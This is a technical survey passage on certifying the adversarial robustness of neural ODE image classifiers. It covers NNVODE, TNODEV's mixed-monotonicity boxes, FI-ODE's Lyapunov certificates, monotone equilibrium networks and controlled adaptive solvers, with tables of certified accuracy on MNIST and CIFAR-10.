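The study counts an image as robust if its predicted label cannot change, even if that label is wrong, so these shares are not quite certified accuracies. The sample has only 50 images, so each one accounts for two percentage points. At 1,064 seconds per image, verifying the biggest network on all 10,000 MNIST test images would take about 123 days on the same computer.

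The radii are very small. MNIST stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the region for ε = 0.5/255 contains no stored image except the original. At 2/255, each pixel can change by up to two levels, or 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test, only 80 pixels could change, but by up to 25.5 levels, or 0.1. NNVODE proved 78% of the images robust for CNODE_S and all of them for CNODE_M and CNODE_L. Certified training later made it possible to prove robustness at much larger radii with every pixel free to change.

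The toolbox has since grown in other directions. NNV3, its 2026 version, still supports neural ODEs, but Tumlin and colleagues evaluated it on other types of network. The CNODE classifiers were used again that year to test a competing tool.

### TNODEV: sampling, moving boxes and splitting

The verifier in *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) first computes loose bounds quickly. If these are not enough, it divides the input region and tries again on the parts.

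It starts by looking for a counterexample. It picks corners, the centre and random points of the input region and follows each one to time T with a numerical solver. If any of them ends in the wrong class, the search stops. This catches obvious failures with little computation, but in a region with 784 dimensions it is a much weaker search than PGD, which uses gradients.

If the search finds nothing, TNODEV encloses the reachable states in a box using mixed monotonicity, a method that tracks only the box's lower corner ℓ and upper corner u over time. To keep every trajectory inside the box, the lower bound ℓ_i on a component z_i must never rise faster than z_i does in any true state that touches that bound. The rate for ℓ_i therefore uses ℓ_j where a larger z_j raises the rate of change of z_i, and u_j where a larger z_j lowers it.

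A decomposition function D(z, ẑ) expresses this choice. It must equal g(z) when its two arguments are the same. Its component D_i must never fall when some other component z_j rises, and must never rise when any component of ẑ rises. The corners then follow

dℓ/dt = D(ℓ, u) and du/dt = D(u, ℓ).

If a true state z touches the lower face of the box at z_i = ℓ_i, these rules give D_i(ℓ, u) ≤ D_i(z, z) = g_i(z). The face moves up no faster than the state, so the state stays inside. Coogan explains in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems* that one trajectory of this system, which has twice as many components as the original, gives a box around all the reachable states.

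TNODEV builds D from bounds on the Jacobian of g. It first uses CORA to enclose all states the trajectories can visit between times 0 and T, then bounds each derivative over that set. Suppose the derivative of g_i with respect to z_j lies between −0.2 and 3. Adding 0.2·(z_j − ẑ_j) to g_i gives a function that rises with z_j and falls with ẑ_j, as required. The extra term also pushes the two corners of the box apart, so the box is wider when the sign of a derivative is uncertain.

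The quality of the box depends strongly on the dynamics. For g(z) = −z, the corners simply follow their own trajectories, and the box [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.368, 0.368] by time 1, which is exact. Interval propagation through solver steps could only widen it. But consider a rotation,

dz₁/dt = −z₂ and dz₂/dt = z₁,

starting from the square where both components lie in [−1, 1]. After one full turn, at time 2π, every state is back where it began. The corner equations, however, make the half-width of the box grow as eᵗ, to about 535. At each moment they combine the worst value of z₁ with the worst value of z₂, even if no trajectory has both.

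*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) introduced this method for neural ODEs and demonstrated it on two small systems, a spiral and a fixed-point attractor. In TNODEV's tests on the same systems, the looseness varied greatly. On the nonlinear spiral, TNODEV took 0.30 seconds and NNV 2.0 took 4.20 seconds, but TNODEV's set was four times as wide. On the five-component attractor, TNODEV was about seven times faster, and its set was slightly narrower than the box around NNV 2.0's star set.

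TNODEV solves the corner equations with an ordinary numerical solver, which leaves a gap in the proof. The theorem guarantees that the exact corner trajectories enclose the reachable states, but the solver only approximates them. For g(z) = −z, two Euler steps of length 0.5 would place the corners inside the true range. A more accurate solver makes such an error much smaller, and a loose box usually still contains the reachable states despite it. Sayed and colleagues call the tool sound, but for this step that is justified only if someone also bounds the solver's error and widens the box accordingly.

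Before TNODEV, *PIRK* (Devonport, Khaled and colleagues, 2020) computed boxes of the same kind with a fixed-step fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, for systems with up to 4 billion components.

When a box is too loose to prove the property, TNODEV halves the input region along one dimension and repeats the calculation on both halves. The proof is complete once the property has been proved for every part. The best general rule for choosing a dimension multiplies each dimension's width by the largest derivative bound in its column of the Jacobian, then splits the one with the highest product. On a 12-dimensional cart-and-pole benchmark, this rule needed 63 rounds and 56 seconds, while always splitting the widest dimension took 2,037 rounds and 2.7 minutes. Splitting is much less promising for images, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels would create 2⁷⁸⁴ regions.

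### Boxes against star sets on 50 images

Sayed and colleagues first tried mixed monotonicity on CNODE_S and CNODE_M. When all pixels could change, it verified no images within their limits. It succeeded only when a single pixel could change, taking about 26 minutes per image. They attribute the failures to bounds that widen cumulatively over time in a large block whose components all influence one another, as in the rotation example.

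The reported comparison therefore replaces the simulation with the exact formula z(T) = M·z(0) + k. This removes the solver error discussed above, leaving only rounding and similar small errors in computing the exponential. NNV 2.0 processes the convolutional layers and produces a star set, which TNODEV converts into a box. TNODEV then computes the smallest box that contains the block's outputs, and NNV 2.0 processes the output layer. Neither tool splits the input region. The experiment thus compares two ways of representing a set inside one linear block and does not test mixed monotonicity or splitting.

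TNODEV can convert the star set in two ways. The tight conversion solves linear programs to find the exact range of each component, while the fast one ignores the inequalities that the ReLUs added. The results are for the first 50 MNIST test images with ε = 0.5/255.

| Classifier | Method | Images proved robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNODE_S | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.83 s |
| CNODE_S | TNODEV, fast conversion | 29 | 2.20 s |
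| CNODE_S | TNODEV, tight conversion | 29 | 22.97 s |
| CNODE_M | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 s |
| CNODE_M | TNODEV, fast conversion | 30 | 0.83 s |
| CNODE_M | TNODEV, tight conversion | 30 | 35.87 s |

With the fast conversion, TNODEV is about 5 times faster than NNV 2.0 on CNODE_S and 200 times faster on CNODE_M, but on each network it fails to prove robustness for 20 images that NNV 2.0 proves robust. This gap grows quickly with the radius. At ε = 1/255, TNODEV proved 1 of 50 images robust on each network, whereas Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had proved 96% and 100% of their own samples robust at that radius.

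The rotation shows how a box can lose an image even when it is as small as possible. Start from the same square and stop after an eighth of a turn. The final states are

z₁(T) = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂(T) = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,

and each of them ranges over [−1.41, 1.41]. Suppose the correct logit leads by 2 + z₁(T) + z₂(T). The sum of the two final components equals √2·z₁, so the lead is never below 0.59 and the image is robust. A verifier that has only the box must allow both components to be −1.41 at once, which gives a lead of −0.83. The proof fails because of a corner that no trajectory reaches. A star set stores the rotated square itself and gives the correct 0.59.

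In the MNIST blocks, each output component can depend on hundreds of input components. On representative images, the total width of the box grew by a factor of 6.9 in the CNODE_S block and 8.4 in the CNODE_M block. Sayed and colleagues attribute the entire gap to the block, partly because the tight and fast conversions verified the same number of images. However, both conversions produce a box, which discards the fact that neighbouring features depend on the same pixels, so some of the loss may occur before the block.

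A verifier can also avoid part of the loss without star sets by multiplying the output weights by M before inserting the box. In the rotation example, this gives the exact lead of 0.59. The same merging can also be done in the CNODE classifiers because the layer after their block is linear.

### What a flow certificate covers

All of these certificates apply to the exact solution of the differential equation, called its flow. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define a block's reachable set by that solution, which the matrix exponential computes directly. A deployed neural ODE classifier normally returns the output of a numerical solver, a different function that a flow certificate does not cover. Experiments by Ott and colleagues showed that the difference can matter in practice. With linear dynamics, the developer can remove it by deploying M and k in place of the solver. Nonlinear blocks generally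 have no such formula, so their proofs must bound either the solver's error or, as in GAINS, the solver's calculations.

With a bound on the solver's error, a proof about the exact flow can also apply to the deployed classifier, and vice versa. Suppose a certificate for the flow shows that the correct logit exceeds every other by at least 0.3 throughout the region. If the solver's error changes each of these margins by at most 0.2, the deployed classifier still has a margin of at least 0.1, so it is certified too. In 2025, Sayed and colleagues applied this idea to a neural ODE and the residual block that one Euler step produces, so that a safety proof for either model could apply to the other.

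## A Lyapunov certificate for image classifiers, 2022 to 2023

Reachability tools follow a whole set of states from time 0 to time T, and their bounds tend to loosen along the way. *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022, a different team from that of the gradient-masking study) avoids this by checking only the boundary of the region where the correct class scores highest. If the state moves inwards at every point on that boundary, no trajectory can leave the region, so the verifier doesn't need to compute any trajectories. The team developed the method mainly for controllers, testing it on a self-balancing segway, and then applied it to image classifiers.

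### LyaNet, the predecessor

The training method comes from Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*. They treat the cross-entropy loss V of the current state as a Lyapunov function and penalize states where V falls more slowly than κ·V, for a chosen rate κ. If no state violated this condition, V would shrink at least as fast as e^(−κt). Suppose an altered image adds at most L·ε to the rate of change of V. The loss at time 1 is then at most

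V(0)·e^(−κ) + (L·ε/κ)·(1 − e^(−κ)),

and the label is safe if this stays below ln 2, the threshold that also appears in interval training.

LyaNet has no certified accuracies, because training checks the condition only at sampled states and does nothing to keep L small. Under PGD attacks with an l-infinity radius of 8/255, LyaNet raised accuracy from 24.3% to 41.0% on CIFAR-10, but only from 7.2% to 8.9% on CIFAR-100.

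### The image as a parameter of the dynamics

In most neural ODE classifiers, the image determines the starting state. FI-ODE follows LyaNet in starting every image from the same state and letting the image influence the rate of change throughout:

dη/dt = f(η, x), with η(0) = (0.1, …, 0.1).

The state η has one component for each of the ten classes. The components are never negative and always add up to 1, so the state moves on the probability simplex. The largest component at time T gives the predicted label, with no output layer. All ten components start equal, so the initial state is on the boundary between all the classes.

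An encoder with four convolutional and three linear layers converts the image into a vector. The three-layer dynamics network g takes this vector and η and computes an initial rate of change for η. A projection then replaces this rate with the nearest vector f whose components add up to zero and satisfy f_i ≥ −α(η_i), where α(η_i) = 100·(e^(0.02·η_i) − 1), or roughly 2·η_i. The zero sum keeps the components of η adding up to 1, and the lower bound slows a component's fall as it approaches zero and keeps it from becoming negative.

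### Why the label is safe

For an image of class y, Huang and colleagues use the Lyapunov function

V_y(η) = 1 − (η_y − max of the other η_i).

The expression in brackets is the correct class's lead over the strongest other class. V_y is 0 at the corner where η_y = 1, 1 where the correct class ties for first, and above 1 where another class leads. The boundary of the correct region is therefore where V_y = 1, and the starting point lies on this boundary.

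If class i is the strongest rival, V_y changes at the rate f_i − f_y. Suppose this rate is negative everywhere on the boundary, so that the correct component grows faster than every rival it is tied with. The lead starts at zero and immediately becomes positive. It could return to zero only if it were not growing when it got there, but it grows at every tie. The correct class therefore still leads at time T, however large T is.

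This is a special case of Nagumo's 1942 theorem, which also allows a rate of zero. A zero rate is not enough for a classifier, because if f = 0 everywhere, the state stays at its starting point, where all ten classes are tied.

The condition must also hold for altered images. If x′ differs from x by at most ε in the l2 norm, f changes by at most ε·L_f, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the image. The rate of change of V_y then shifts by at most L_V times that amount, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V_y. It is therefore enough to check the original image against a stricter condition:

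rate of change of V_y ≤ −ε·L_V·L_f at every boundary point.

L_V is √2, because moving η by a distance of 1 changes the difference between two components by at most √2. The network's layers are built so that L_f = 1. At the CIFAR-10 radius of ε = 36/255 ≈ 0.141, the required margin is therefore 0.141 · 1.414 · 1 ≈ 0.2. When another component ties with the correct one, the correct component minus the other must increase at a rate of at least 0.2. This figure does not yet include an allowance for checking only a finite number of boundary points.

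The perturbation enters the condition only through ε·L_f, and the number of pixels does not appear. NNVODE and TNODEV, by contrast, have to propagate a set of altered images through every layer.

### Training without a solver

FI-ODE inherits LyaNet's hinge loss,

max{0, rate of change of V_y + κ·V_y},

which is zero wherever V_y falls fast enough. For each training image, the program draws 512 random states and evaluates the loss at each of them, so it never solves the differential equation during training. The image experiments used κ = 2. At a tie, where V_y = 1, the loss thus asks for a rate of −2, ten times the margin that the CIFAR-10 certificate needs. This is also about the fastest rate the projection permits.

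The first change from LyaNet is to use orthogonal layers, whose weight matrices preserve or shrink distances. ReLU does not increase distances either, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to both the image and the state. Huang and colleagues estimate that the Lipschitz bound would be around 10⁸ without this restriction. The required margin would then be about 20 million, far above the limit of 2.

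The second change is in where the random states are sampled. LyaNet samples the state space uniformly, so much of its training uses states the certificate does not need. FI-ODE also samples uniformly for the first ten epochs, then gradually shifts until, by epoch 60, it samples only inside the correct region.

### Covering the boundary with a grid

A low training loss at random states does not prove anything about the states in between, so Huang and colleagues base their proof on a grid of all boundary points whose components are multiples of 1/N. They show that every boundary point lies within 1/N of a grid point in each component. With ten classes and N = 40, the grid has 41.3 million points, about 2% of the number needed to cover the whole simplex at the same spacing.

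The condition must also hold between grid points. With N = 40, a boundary point can differ from the nearest grid point by up to 0.025 in each of ten components, a distance of up to 0.079. The network's outputs change by no more than that distance, so the margin falls by at most √2 · 0.079 ≈ 0.11 between grid points. Each grid point therefore needs a margin of about 0.31 instead of 0.2. With N = 20, the possible drop doubles, and each grid point needs a margin of about 0.42.

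Huang and colleagues also tried CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bound propagation, to bound the dynamics network around each grid point. CROWN cannot handle the projection, so they derived separate interval bounds for it. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141.

| Bound between points | N | Grid points | Time | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 20 | 367,000 | 1.03 s | 0% |
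| Lipschitz constant | 30 | 5.5 million | 1.37 s | 27.40% |
| Lipschitz constant | 40 | 41.3 million | 2.8 s | 33.46% |
| CROWN | 40 | 41.3 million | 240 s | 42.27% |

The dynamics differ from image to image, so the times are presumably per image. If so, checking all 10,000 test images with CROWN would take about 28 days on the single graphics card used.

The grid also limits the number of classes. With 100 classes, as in CIFAR-100, and N = 40, the boundary grid would have more than 10²⁷ points. A block with hundreds of state components would also need too many grid points.

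### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues trained three other versions of the classifier and certified them the same way. The attack was AutoAttack, and the l2 radius was again 0.141.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss, orthogonal layers | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| LyaNet with orthogonal layers | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
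| LyaNet with the new sampling schedule | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
| FI-ODE | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

Most of the certified accuracy comes from combining the Lyapunov loss with orthogonal layers. The sampling schedule adds only 0.84 points of certified accuracy, which may be within the variation between training runs, but it raises clean accuracy by more than five points. The version without orthogonal layers survives AutoAttack most often, but its Lipschitz bound is too large to certify any of its images. Its lack of certificates is therefore not evidence that the network is fragile. Even with FI-ODE, a quarter of the test images survive the attack but have no certificate, so their robustness is undecided.

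The certified images can be classified without solving the differential equation. The starting point lies on the boundary, where the certificate requires f_y to exceed every other component of f by at least 0.2. A discrete classifier could evaluate f once at the starting point and choose the largest component. It would give every certified image the same label as the neural ODE does, and the same Lipschitz argument would certify that label at the same radius. With the weights of FI-ODE, this one-step classifier must therefore have a certified accuracy of at least 42.27%. Solving the equation may still improve accuracy on the other images.

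In *Certifiably Robust Neural ODE with Learning-Based Barrier Function*, Yang, Jia and colleagues also train a neural ODE with functions that keep its state inside a region. They put less emphasis on individual certificates and derive a statistical guarantee of how well robustness generalizes.

### Monotone equilibrium networks

Huang and colleagues compared FI-ODE mainly with monotone equilibrium networks (monDEQs), which are also continuous-depth models in a loose sense. Instead of following a state to a fixed end time, such a network returns the state z that solves

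z = ReLU(W·z + U·x + u),

and a linear layer converts z into logits. The solution is a resting point of the equation dz/dt = −z + ReLU(W·z + U·x + u). A constraint on W, with a strength m > 0, guarantees that there is exactly one solution.

*Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, 2021) bounds the Lipschitz constant from x to z by ‖U‖/m, where ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which U stretches a vector. An image is certified if its logit margin exceeds any change this bound allows. The check takes almost no compute per image, but one constant must cover all images and all directions.

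*Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) bounds the margin separately for each image. It expresses each ReLU exactly through polynomial equations and inequalities, then relaxes the problem into a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices. An image needs up to nine such programs, one for each wrong class, each taking about 150 seconds. The paper's network, called Semi-MonDEQ in the comparison, has only 87 hidden neurons.

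The MNIST results in the l2 norm are as follows.

| Classifier | Radius | Test images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monDEQ with Lipschitz bound | 0.1 | 10,000 | 95.60% | 83.09% |
| Semi-MonDEQ | 0.1 | 100 | 99% | 99% |
| FI-ODE | 0.1 | 10,000 | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| monDEQ with Lipschitz bound | 0.2 | 10,000 | 95.60% | 50.56% |
| FI-ODE | 0.2 | 10,000 | 99.35% | 81.65% |

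FI-ODE clearly beats the plain Lipschitz bound. The comparison with Semi-MonDEQ is inconclusive, because 99 certified images out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere above about 94%. The semidefinite programs account for only part of the 99%, since the plain Lipschitz bound certifies 91% of the same images on the same network.

These radii are small when every pixel can change. An l2 radius of 0.1 covers all changes of up to 0.1/28 = 0.0036 per pixel, slightly less than one of MNIST's 255 brightness steps. The NNVODE experiments used similar radii, but FI-ODE has nonlinear dynamics, and its results cover the full test set. Chen and colleagues measured the difference between the norms directly. Their method certified 99% of images at an l-infinity radius of 0.01, 24% at 0.05 and none at 0.1, where PGD attacks succeeded on all but 15%.

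On CIFAR-10, the monDEQ with the Lipschitz bound reached 7.37% certified accuracy at a radius of only 0.01, so its figure at 0.141 must be lower. In 2023, Havens, Araujo and colleagues overtook FI-ODE in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*. Their equilibrium network reached 56.2% certified accuracy at 0.141, although its clean accuracy was only 65.5%. They first trained a discrete network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which already had 55.5% certified accuracy, then converted it to an exactly equivalent equilibrium network and fine-tuned it. The same kind of equilibrium network trained from scratch reached only 36.1%. As with FI-ODE, most of the certified robustness can be traced to a discrete Lipschitz-constrained network.

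### Solvers that take finite steps

The gap between the exact solution and the solver's output also affects equilibrium networks. Craft, the verifier in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021), certifies the exact solution of a monDEQ rather than the output of any particular solver.

Nagumo's theorem likewise concerns exact trajectories. A numerical solver takes discrete steps, and a step that starts inside the correct region can cross the boundary. Suppose there are two classes and the lead m of the correct class follows dm/dt = 0.3 − 20·m. At a tie the lead grows at a rate of 0.3, so the boundary condition holds. Starting from a tie, the exact lead rises towards 0.015 and never becomes negative. Euler's method with a step of 0.2 moves from 0 to 0.06 and then to −0.12, which gives the wrong label.

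Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suspected this kind of problem in a second version of LyaNet, which imposes the condition at coarse time steps. That version did not improve robustness, and accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 11.2% to 9.0%.

In the two-class example, the flow reverses very close to the boundary. FI-ODE's orthogonal layers prevent such sharp reversals, which makes it possible to calculate a safe step size. Suppose the correct class y leads a rival i by d. The two classes tie for first place at some boundary point within √2·d of the current state, and the certificate guarantees that g_y exceeds g_i at that point. Since g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, g_y − g_i is at most √2 · √2·d = 2d lower at the current state than at the boundary point. The lead therefore shrinks at a rate of at most 2d, or about 2.04·d after accounting for the projection. An Euler step of length h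 leaves a lead of at least (1 − 2.04·h)·d.

This remains positive for steps of up to 0.49, and the projection keeps the state on the simplex. A tie, such as the one at the start, becomes a lead because the condition holds there directly. The certificate therefore carries over from the exact flow to Euler's method, provided the condition holds with some slack. The argument treats each step separately, so an adaptive solver can choose different step sizes for different images.

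The result also extends to Heun's method, because one Heun step ends halfway between the old state and the state after two Euler steps, and the correct region contains the midpoint of any two of its points. Dormand–Prince steps do not reduce to averages of this kind, because the method gives some of its evaluations negative weights. A certificate for a classifier that uses Dormand–Prince would need a separate bound on the solver's error or calculations.

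## Controlled adaptive solvers, 2022 to 2023: limiting the step sizes so that they can be enumerated

FI-ODE's certificate does not extend to Dormand–Prince steps. The GAINS framework covers them by bounding the solver's own calculations. This works only if the verifier can list the steps the solver might take, so GAINS uses a controlled adaptive solver (CAS), which still adjusts its step size to the image but can choose only from a discrete set of sizes. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues presented the idea in a 2022 workshop paper, *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, and published the full version in 2023.

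### From a range of errors to a range of steps

Suppose a verifier examines one Dormand–Prince step (p = 5) of length h, and the normalized error δ ranges from 0.01 to 3 over the region of allowed images. The usual adaptive rule multiplies h by δ^(−1/5), which is 2.51 at δ = 0.01 and 0.80 at δ = 3. Since δ varies continuously across the region, the next step size can be anything from 0.80h to 2.51h.

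The times spread out as well. For images with δ above 1, the solver goes back to the starting time t and retries with a step between 0.80h and h. For the others, it moves on to t + h and continues with a step between h and 2.51h. If it accepts all of these steps, it reaches a time between t + 0.80h and t + h for the first group and between t + 2h and t + 3.51h for the second.

If a verifier treated the step size h as an unknown with a lower and an upper bound, it would have to bound h·g(z), a product of two uncertain quantities, which linear bounds can only approximate. Its bounds would also mix states from different times. The calculation would have no fixed number of layers, because the solver reaches the end time in fewer steps for some images than for others.

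### The controlled rule

Zeqiri and colleagues replace the usual update with three cases:

- if δ ≤ α^(−p), the solver accepts the step and multiplies h by α;
- if α^(−p) < δ ≤ 1, it accepts the step and keeps h;
- if δ > 1, it divides h by α and repeats the step.

The update factor α is a whole number greater than 1. Making a step α times longer multiplies δ by about α^p, so if δ is at most α^(−p), the longer step should still be acceptable. With α = 2 and p = 5, the threshold is 1/32, or about 0.031. The table shows both rules applied to the example.

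| Normalized error δ | Time after the attempt | Next step size, usual rule | Next step size, CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.031 | t + h | 2h to 2.51h | 2h |
| 0.031 to 1 | t + h | h to 2h | h |
| 1 to 3 | t | 0.80h to h | h/2 |

The controlled solver can thus reach only three combinations of time and step size. A second step leads to at most nine.

In the earlier example, where g(z) = −z and p = 2, the ordinary solver used every step size between 0.1 and 0.2 as the input ranged from 0.25 to 1. With the same tolerance and first trial step, a CAS with α = 2 rejects step sizes of 0.5 and 0.25 for all these inputs. It accepts 0.125 if z is at most 0.64 and otherwise uses 0.0625, so only two first steps are possible.

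An input just below 0.64 then reaches time 1 in eight steps of 0.125. An input just above 0.64 takes two steps of 0.0625 and then seven of 0.125. If the solver continues from the Euler result each time, the output jumps from 0.2199 to 0.2209 at the threshold, about 0.4%. Between jumps, the step sizes do not depend on the input, so an attacker who treats them as constants gets the exact gradient. This removes one possible cause of gradient masking.

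The number of paths is finite but can triple with every attempted step, reaching 59,049 after ten. Many of these paths pass through the same combinations of time and step size, so a verifier can merge them.

Exact verification is hard even with discrete steps. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that, for neural ODEs with piecewise-linear dynamics and only five state components, deciding whether a discretized trajectory enters a given region is NP-complete when the number of steps is at most comparable to the size of the problem description. With no time limit on the trajectory, no algorithm can answer the question in every case. The proof uses one particular discretization, but the paper concludes that the difficulty grows with integration time whatever the solver's design. GAINS avoids this difficulty by computing bounds instead of exact answers.

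*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) also restricts the step sizes to a prepared set, but does so to save computation. It deals with linear systems, and the verifier itself picks the time step, taking shorter steps where the reachable set comes close to an unsafe region and trying longer ones later. Changing the step normally requires computing a matrix exponential, which is slow, so the method computes a library of discretized systems in advance and switches between them.

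### The first step, the last step and the limits

Except for adjustments near the end time, every step size of a CAS is the first step size multiplied or divided by α some number of times. If the first step size depended on the image, all later step sizes would change with it, and the verifier would again have to handle a continuous range of step sizes.

Zeqiri and colleagues therefore compute the first step from the data only during training. The solver begins with a trial step of length

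‖z(0)‖₁ / (100·‖g(z(0), 0)‖₁),

which would move the state by about 1% of its size. It then applies the usual update rule once, to find a step that should pass the error test. Over the course of training it keeps a running average of these first steps, in which each new value has a weight of 0.1. At inference, every image starts with the stored average. This also spares the verifier the division in the formula, which linear bounds handle poorly.

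If a step from the current time t would go past the end time T, the solver shortens it to T − t. For example, if T = 1 and the step size stays at 0.3, three steps reach time 0.9 and the fourth has length 0.1. The shortened size may not belong to the original set, but it depends only on t, so it adds only finitely many cases.

The experiments used Dormand–Prince with α = 2, a tolerance of 0.005, a minimum step size of 0.02 and at most two rejections after the solver had shortened a step to fit the end time. With T = 1, at most six regular step sizes fit between 0.02 and 1. If the solver would have to break the minimum step size or the rejection limit, it ignores the tolerance, fixes its step size and accepts all remaining steps. On the image and time-series datasets, this happened only early in training. A certificate stays valid even then, provided the verifier follows the same rule, because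 it covers the solver's output and not the exact solution. However, the output may approximate that solution poorly.

The tolerance is strict for a large block. The formula for δ adds up the differences over all 512 components of the MNIST block, so the solver accepts a step only if they average less than 0.00001 per component. This makes it hard for a verifier to narrow down the solver's choice. If the verifier can only show that each difference lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001, δ may be anywhere from 0 to about 10, and all three cases of the rule remain possible.

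A certificate computed for one image may also fail to hold when the solver processes several images together. Zeqiri and colleagues built CAS into torchdiffeq, a library of ODE solvers. According to the documentation of torchode, another such library, torchdiffeq treats a batch of images as one large system with a single solver state, so the other images in the batch can change the steps used for a given image. For the certificate to apply, the deployed solver would have to process each image separately or keep a separate step size for each, as torchode does.

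### How many extra steps the restriction costs

Zeqiri and colleagues argue that a CAS needs at most α times as many steps as the adaptive solver it replaces, because it should use the largest available step size that doesn't exceed the adaptive solver's ideal step. With α = 2, that size is more than half the ideal step. The average ratio should be lower. If the ideal steps are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the available sizes, the CAS takes 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times as many steps.

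The argument assumes that the ordinary solver never changes its step size by more than a factor of α in a single update. With α = 2 and p = 5, its update rule violates this assumption whenever δ is below 1/32 or above 32. In Zeqiri and colleagues' own illustration of the two solvers, δ falls to 1/64, where the ordinary rule lengthens the step by a factor of 2.30.

The bound can then fail. With a first step of 0.02, an end time of 1 and dynamics so smooth that δ stays close to zero, the usual rule, which has no cap on growth, covers the remaining 0.98 in its second step. The CAS needs six steps, of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.38. Large errors cause a similar delay. At δ = 100, the usual rule shortens the step to 0.40h immediately, whereas the CAS will probably reject both h and h/2 before it succeeds with h/4. These delays grow only with the logarithm of the change in step size, so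 they matter most when the integration takes just a few steps.

A CAS could match the speed of a solver that uses the usual rule and still be slower than one with a better controller. Numerical analysts call the usual rule an integral controller. The *Controller API* documentation for SciML, a collection of scientific software, says it "should only be used rarely in practice" because it is inefficient for many problems.

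### Comparisons with ordinary Dormand–Prince

Zeqiri and colleagues first compared the two versions of Dormand–Prince on the equation

dz/dt = z·cos(0.8·cos²(t) + t).

Zeqiri and colleagues solved the equation up to time 5 from 2,000 random starting points between −2.5 and 2.5, using eleven tolerances from 10⁻⁶ to 2.42. They took the reference values from a more precise eighth-order solver. The two versions had similar average errors when they took similar average numbers of steps. This is a mild test because the equation's right-hand side is z times a function of time that always stays between −1 and 1. The equation is therefore linear in z, although Zeqiri and colleagues describe it as nonlinear.

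Zeqiri and colleagues next compared the two solvers on neural ODEs that had been trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the ordinary solver. They ran both solvers on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and measured the error against a run with a tolerance 100 times stricter. At equal tolerance, the CAS tended to take more steps, but its error was much smaller among images that needed the same number of steps. Comparing images by step count probably favours the CAS, because if it takes more steps on most images, those it finishes in, say, four steps are likely to be easier than those the ordinary solver finishes in four.

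A further run avoids most of this problem. When its tolerance was halved, the ordinary solver tended to take more steps than the CAS and still had larger errors. Halving the tolerance shortens the ordinary solver's steps by only about 13%, so the CAS can't have needed many more steps on these networks than the ordinary solver did at the original tolerance.

Zeqiri and colleagues trained and tested separate networks with each solver to see whether the choice of solver affects accuracy. The table shows averages over three training runs, with the ordinary solver's figure first and the CAS figure second. The attack was PGD in the l-infinity norm, and adversarial training used a radius of 0.11.

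| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.2% / 98.8% | 24.5% / 23.2% | 1.9% / 2.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.2% / 99.2% | 95.9% / 95.4% | 88.5% / 88.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 90.3% / 88.6% | 1.3% / 0.1% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 80.8% / 80.9% | 70.3% / 70.2% | 53.6% / 47.1% |

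Accuracy is higher with the ordinary solver more often than with the CAS, but at ε = 0.2 on MNIST, the adversarially trained networks kept 59.4% accuracy with the CAS and 54.6% with the ordinary solver. Zeqiri and colleagues call the differences statistically insignificant because the ranges of one standard deviation around the averages overlap in every setting. In the printed figures, the ranges for clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST after standard training do not overlap (89.9% to 90.7% and 87.4% to 89.8%), but the gap is small enough to be due to rounding. Three runs are too few to rule out a loss of one or two points, but there is no sign of a large one.

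### Attacks on the solver's path

If small changes to an image left the solver's path unchanged, a verifier would need to check only one sequence of steps. Zeqiri and colleagues tested whether this holds on MNIST, using an attack designed to change the path without regard to the label.

The attack uses PGD to push the normalized errors of the first two steps across a threshold of the CAS rule. With α = 2 and p = 5, the thresholds are 1/32 and 1. The attack moves each error towards the nearest threshold, raising it if it is below 1/32 or between the midpoint (about 0.52) and 1, and lowering it otherwise. Seven variants, each with 100 PGD iterations, divide the effort between the two steps differently. The attack succeeds if any variant finds an allowed image with a different sequence of times and step sizes. The table shows how often it succeeded on the first 1,000 test images.

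| Training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial, ε_t = 0.11 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Certified, ε_t = 0.11 | 73.4% | 86.3% | 95.5% |
| Certified, ε_t = 0.22 | 65.2% | 75.3% | 82.2% |

These figures are lower bounds, since a stronger attack might change the path for more images. Even after certified training, allowed changes to the image can alter the path for at least 65% of the images at ε = 0.1. A proof that followed only the original image's path would leave out some of the possible calculations for those images.

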